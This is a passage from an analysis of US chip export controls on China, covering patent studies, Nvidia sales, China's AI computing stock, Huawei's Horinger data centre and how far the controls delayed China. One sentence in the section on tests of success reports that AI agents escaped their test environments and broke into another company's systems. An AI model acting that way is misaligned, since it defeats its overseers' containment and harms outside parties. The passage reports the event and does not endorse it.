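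The two patent studies of the Entity List contradict each other, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues looked only at publicly traded companies, while Cao and colleagues included private ones and weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. Cao and colleagues also found that the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Companies that had relied on their own researchers did not patent less, and on some measures patented more. This suggests that being on the list hurts a company mainly by cutting it off from foreign knowledge, which fits Allen's argument about toolmakers.

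The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that the restricted fields build on. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) likewise found that sanctioned firms and their customers did worse, while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and did more original research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers stop selling to restricted customers. Those customers then quickly find other suppliers, Chinese and foreign, according to *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary of the research by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In chipmaking, the restricted customer would be SMIC, and the supplier that gains would be Naura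 or AMEC.

Trade shifted between countries in a similar way. After the American controls, the European Union's exports of chipmaking machines to China were 139% higher, and Japan's 65% higher, than Bonnet and colleagues would otherwise have expected. Some of the increase was stockpiling, but Chinese plants did not run short of machines in general. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but they could not separate advanced chips from ordinary ones, which make up most of the total.

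All of these studies could miss a national response to the controls. Suppose the controls frighten Beijing into subsidising the whole industry, and patents rise by 20% at unlisted firms but by only 8% at firms on the Entity List, which the controls also damage. If both groups started at 100 patents, a difference-in-differences study would compare 108 with 120 and report a 10% fall, even though the controls had increased patents in both groups. This scenario is plausible, because critics of the controls say a national response has happened.

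Other American measures, including tariffs, came at the same time as the controls. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs applied for fewer patents, so researchers who ignore tariffs could wrongly attribute that decline to the controls. Albertson and colleagues could include only firms that still published accounts three years after being put on the list, so their results leave out any that had closed. Most of the patent data also end before the October 2022 controls could have had much effect. Patent counts also don't measure chip production, since SMIC could apply for twice as many patents without getting any more working dies from a wafer.

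The statistics support only the narrow conclusion that cutting off a Chinese company tends to help its Chinese suppliers. The controls therefore probably sped up the adoption of Chinese AI chips and of Chinese etching and deposition machines. But the evidence suggests they slowed advanced manufacturing, because SMIC's worst problems, slow patterning and low yield, exist largely because it couldn't buy the machine it needed.

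### Would selling Nvidia's chips slow Huawei down?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that if chip controls create customers for Huawei, selling more Nvidia chips should take some of them away. He says restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market and licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

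Nvidia's H20 offers a rough test. Nvidia could sell the chip freely in China in 2024, yet IDC's figures imply that Chinese designers' shipments quadrupled that year, from about 200,000 cards to 810,000. H20 sales ended in April 2025, and Chinese shipments doubled that year to about 1.6 million. So Chinese designers grew despite large lawful sales of the H20, and their growth didn't speed up when those sales ended. But the H20 was slow, and a better Nvidia chip might have taken more of Huawei's customers. Huawei's supply in both years also depended heavily on dies from TSMC.

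The H200 was a better chip, but Beijing kept out most of the ones BIS had licensed. According to CSIS's study of localisation, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips.

Supporters of the controls take this as proof that selling can't keep China dependent. In the model, Beijing now chooses *F* itself. If Chinese plants fall 100 chips short of demand, Beijing can admit up to 100 foreign chips without reducing Huawei's sales. Officials seem to have had something like this in mind when they asked companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. American sales would then give China more computing power without slowing its chip industry.

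The extra computing power could be considerable because the shortage is large. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects a fall to 2.2% in 2027. According to the paper, however, controls are unlikely to preserve a performance gap for long.

Huang's side can instead blame the controls for Beijing's refusal. After watching Washington reverse itself over the H20, the Chinese government has good reason not to rely on Nvidia. On this view, the controls destroyed a dependence that sales might have preserved. YMTC's reaction in 2019 supports the argument, since it shows how much a Chinese company would do merely because it feared being cut off. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's products, and have ordered millions of its workstation chips.

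But this is mainly an argument that the United States should not have imposed controls in the first place. Selling now would not necessarily restore the old trust, particularly as Congress could stop the sales again. Allen thinks no American policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign chipmaking machines. AI Frontiers adds that the controls on those machines kept Chinese companies wanting American chips, because SMIC could not make enough of its own. Anyone who wants China to keep buying from Nvidia therefore has a reason to support strict limits on what ASML can sell.

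Supporters of sales also argue that American companies that lose Chinese customers have less to spend on research, and that Chinese rivals may have more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, estimated that losing the entire Chinese market would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales, of which companies in mainland China would pick up about $9 billion (ITIF 2025). Chinese companies would therefore gain less than an eighth of what American companies lost, even in a break far more drastic than the present controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the actual controls had harmed innovation.

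Selling Nvidia chips to China could still slow Huawei if Beijing let in enough of them to leave Chinese production lines idle. Beijing might do so if it decided China's AI companies were falling too far behind to wait for Huawei. But as long as Chinese plants sell everything they make, Beijing can relax its limits on imports a long way before Huawei loses any orders.

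## China's computing power and what the controls have achieved

At the end of 2025, the AI chips inside China had the computing power of roughly 1.9 million H100s. Smuggled chips made up about a third of this total, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The rest, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, came from lawful imports and Chinese chip designers. Chinese companies also rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad.

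ChinaTalk counted each source separately for about the same date and got nearly the same total for chips inside China:

| Source | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | about 1.2 million, with Chinese chips | 460,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | in the figure above | 904,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| All chips in China | about 1.9 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | not counted | 1.03 million |
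| All computing power | | 2.8 million |

Lawful imports are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s by speed of calculation. By memory bandwidth, the same chips equal

1.5 million × 4 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s.

China is therefore better equipped to run finished models than the table suggests. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power, though TSMC made many of the dies.

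Rented capacity is the least certain figure, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Distance hardly slows training, though ChinaTalk cites network delays as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI companies do, was also 2.8 million, though it involved more guesswork. Official figures are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a forecast of 1,037 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of 16-bit computing by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100s. This is close to Epoch's total without the smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on verified Chinese systems give only a lower bound.

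In the newest estimate, the Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for October 2026, including the million rented abroad. If this is right, the stock inside China doubled in under a year, to 3.6 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and only about 40,000 H200s were imported legally. Smugglers and smaller Chinese designers would therefore have had to supply nearly 900,000 of the roughly 1.8 million added.

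Trade data suggest that this figure is high but possible. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, at an average price of around $400,000 a server. That would be about 27,500 servers, or 550,000 H100-equivalents if each held eight chips as fast as the B200. Some of the servers probably held only ordinary processors.

### The American lead

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI, a lead of about seven to one. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have 14.4 million and China 2 million. Counting the 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's reduces the lead to about five to one. Other estimates of the lead range between five to one and ten to one, partly because they treat rented chips differently.

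The gap between individual companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. China could also pool its 2.8 million H100-equivalents in one very large project, but the chips are of many incompatible types and are spread across many sites and owners.

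### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate its capacity. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They judged which buildings were running from water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around fan blades.

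Three buildings at Horinger appear to be in operation. Huawei's sales figures, allowing four months for installation, imply that they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as 0.76 H100s, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is the world's largest and has about 14 times as much.

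Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of site. But the result exaggerates the national gap, because China spreads its chips over more places. Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

The gap between the largest AI data centres in China and elsewhere is likely to widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will have the computing power of 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, the largest would have the equivalent of about 5 million H100s in February 2028, and Horinger would have 3% as much. Electricity isn't holding China back, as *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the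 country ahead in energy but far behind the G7 countries and their partners in chips and cloud computing.

### How much the controls took away

China would have trailed the United States without any controls, so the size of the gap doesn't measure their effect. The calculation has to start from what China would otherwise have had:

net effect = imports prevented − smuggled chips − rented capacity − extra Chinese production.

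Each term should include only what the controls caused. They caused almost all of the smuggling, but ByteDance would probably have rented some chips in Malaysia anyway to serve its users there. The last term could be negative, because the controls on chipmaking machines reduced what SMIC could make.

The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 under two sets of assumptions, in millions of H100-equivalents. In the "leaky controls" case, China would have bought 15% of the world's 20 million, or 3 million, if there had been no controls. It lawfully bought about 0.5 million, so the controls prevented lawful purchases of 2.5 million. Smuggling is well above Epoch's median, and the controls caused all of the renting and added 0.4 million to Chinese production. In the "tight controls" case, China would have bought 25% without controls, smuggling is near the low end, half of the renting would have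 happened anyway, and the effects of the chip and machine controls on Chinese production cancel out.

| Term | Leaky controls | Tight controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports prevented | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rented because of the controls | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra Chinese production | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Net effect | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

If the controls were leaky, China ended up with about 3% less computing power than it would have had without them, compared with 56% less if they were tight. More than half of the difference between these scenarios comes from the estimate of imports prevented, the only term that nobody can observe. Smuggling is the second-largest source, and moving across Epoch's full interval for it would change the result by 1.3 million.

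License requests and AI revenue give some indication of what China would have bought without the controls. Companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China, equal to about 15% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The requests were probably inflated, but buyers might also have wanted more if Blackwells had been available. Money would also have limited purchases, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch. A share nearer 15% than 25% therefore seems more likely, and the net effect through 2025 was probably well under 3.6 million.

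In 2026, BIS licensed about 880,000 chips but Beijing kept most of them out, so those chips no longer count as imports that American controls prevented. They would have been valuable to China. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

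Chinese chip production should matter more by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, with no H200 sales, would raise the American lead in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chipmakers expand slowly, but 5 times if they do well. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, the lead would be 3 to 5 times by 2030.

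### How far Chinese models trail

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. That lead is small given that the United States has about seven times China's computing power. In August, Goujon and colleagues had rated the two countries' AI models at parity. Kimi K3's test scores support that rating, but similar scores can hide differences in reliability or in how many users a company can serve.

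The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes this risk partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's much larger training runs. If American companies block distillation while BIS restricts chip rentals, nobody will be able to tell how much of any new delay came from the chip controls.

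A shortage of chips also does little to stop a single training run. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, one of several claims that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Suppose such a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so it needs

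6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip managed 100 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 of them would finish the training run in about two weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the raw computing power is within China's reach. Keeping 50,000 chips working together is much harder, and developers also need chips for the many experiments that come before the final run.

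DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800s, and its later attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

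### Doing more with fewer chips

Scarcity has given Chinese researchers a reason to save computing power. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency after the October 2022 controls, with more work on topics such as model compression, faster inference, and methods that adapt a model by training only a small part of it.

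Compression is especially useful to a country short of fast memory. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an Ascend 950DT, one user could get at most 57 tokens a second. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chip has to read, which doubles the limit to 114, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied open-source AI software to work on it more often around major American policy events. The weekly rise was 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the controls contributed, because China's government was promoting open-source software anyway and the whole field was growing quickly.

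Efficiency makes a given number of smuggled or Chinese-made chips more valuable. It doesn't necessarily close the gap with American laboratories, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American ones can use them on far more chips.

Chinese companies describe the shortage as serious. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations of catching up, and Tencent and Alibaba have since warned of delays to their expansion. Companies may cite a shortage to excuse weak results or to persuade Beijing to let in more H200s, but the high prices they pay for Nvidia's servers suggest that the shortage is real.

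### Four tests of success

The controls have failed to cut China off completely from restricted chips. China has obtained hundreds of thousands of them, and its companies have used many more abroad. The controls have failed most at the purpose BIS gave in 2022, which was to keep the chips from military users. A weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips, which are much easier to smuggle than the tens of thousands a leading AI company wants.

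The controls have probably caused some delay. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's total grows at that rate, the time it needs to reach the present American level is

ln(American lead) ÷ ln(2.5) years,

or 2.1 years for a lead of seven to one. Only part of this is due to the controls. The same formula, applied to China's computing power with and without them, gives a delay of about two weeks under the leaky assumptions and eleven months under the tight ones. The delay in chipmaking is longer. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, mainly because SMIC and China's memory makers can't buy the best machines.

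Higher cost is the easiest effect of the controls to confirm. Smuggled chips have sold for up to twice the maker's price, and Chinese chips offer less performance for the money. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, although the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's customers therefore pay a large premium for training models and a smaller one for generating answers. State subsidies can cover some of the cost, but they leave less money for other things.

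Any time the controls have gained helps safety or security policy only if the United States uses it for that purpose. Parrack argues that the American lead in chips would let laboratories slow their research without falling behind. A laboratory with 3.5 times the chips of its rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. It could give up some of that advantage and use the chips for safety work.

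Such work has had many problems to address. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Industry leaders then called for slower development, but by early December the United States had not required it. The laboratories also remained poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, and a single stolen model could eliminate the lead. So far the controls have provided an opportunity to address these problems more than they have led to solutions.

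### Are hardware controls futile?

Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips. Efficiency improvements reduce the number of chips needed for a given model, and developers can copy a rival's progress through distillation. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, foreign companies can run it for their own customers, so the Chinese company can gain users around the world without owning the chips that serve them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread in this way.

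The usual reply is that computing power still matters once a country has good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still matter for the economy and for security. A country with seven times the computing power of another can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. This advantage matters much more when AI agents work for hours on software or scientific research, and help to build the next models, than it did when people mostly asked chatbots short questions.

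The shortage can then get worse even as China makes more chips. For example, if China could meet half of its demand, and demand then tripled while supply doubled, it could meet only a third. The Council on Foreign Relations expects something like this. It also claims that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would have matched Nvidia in 2026.

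Measuring chips by computing capacity may also understate the gap. Epoch found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times because newer hardware also moves data faster. China gets some of this newer hardware through smuggling, but most of its stock is older or slower.

The reply is convincing about how many AI systems China can run but less so about whether it can build a dangerous one. A cyberattack or a weapons project might need a few thousand copies of a good model, and China has enough chips for that. The value of a lead measured in months also depends on how fast AI improves. Rhodium Group identifies the pace of improvement as the central disagreement in Washington. Supporters of strict controls think that AI systems able to build their own successors could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang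 and others expect gradual progress.
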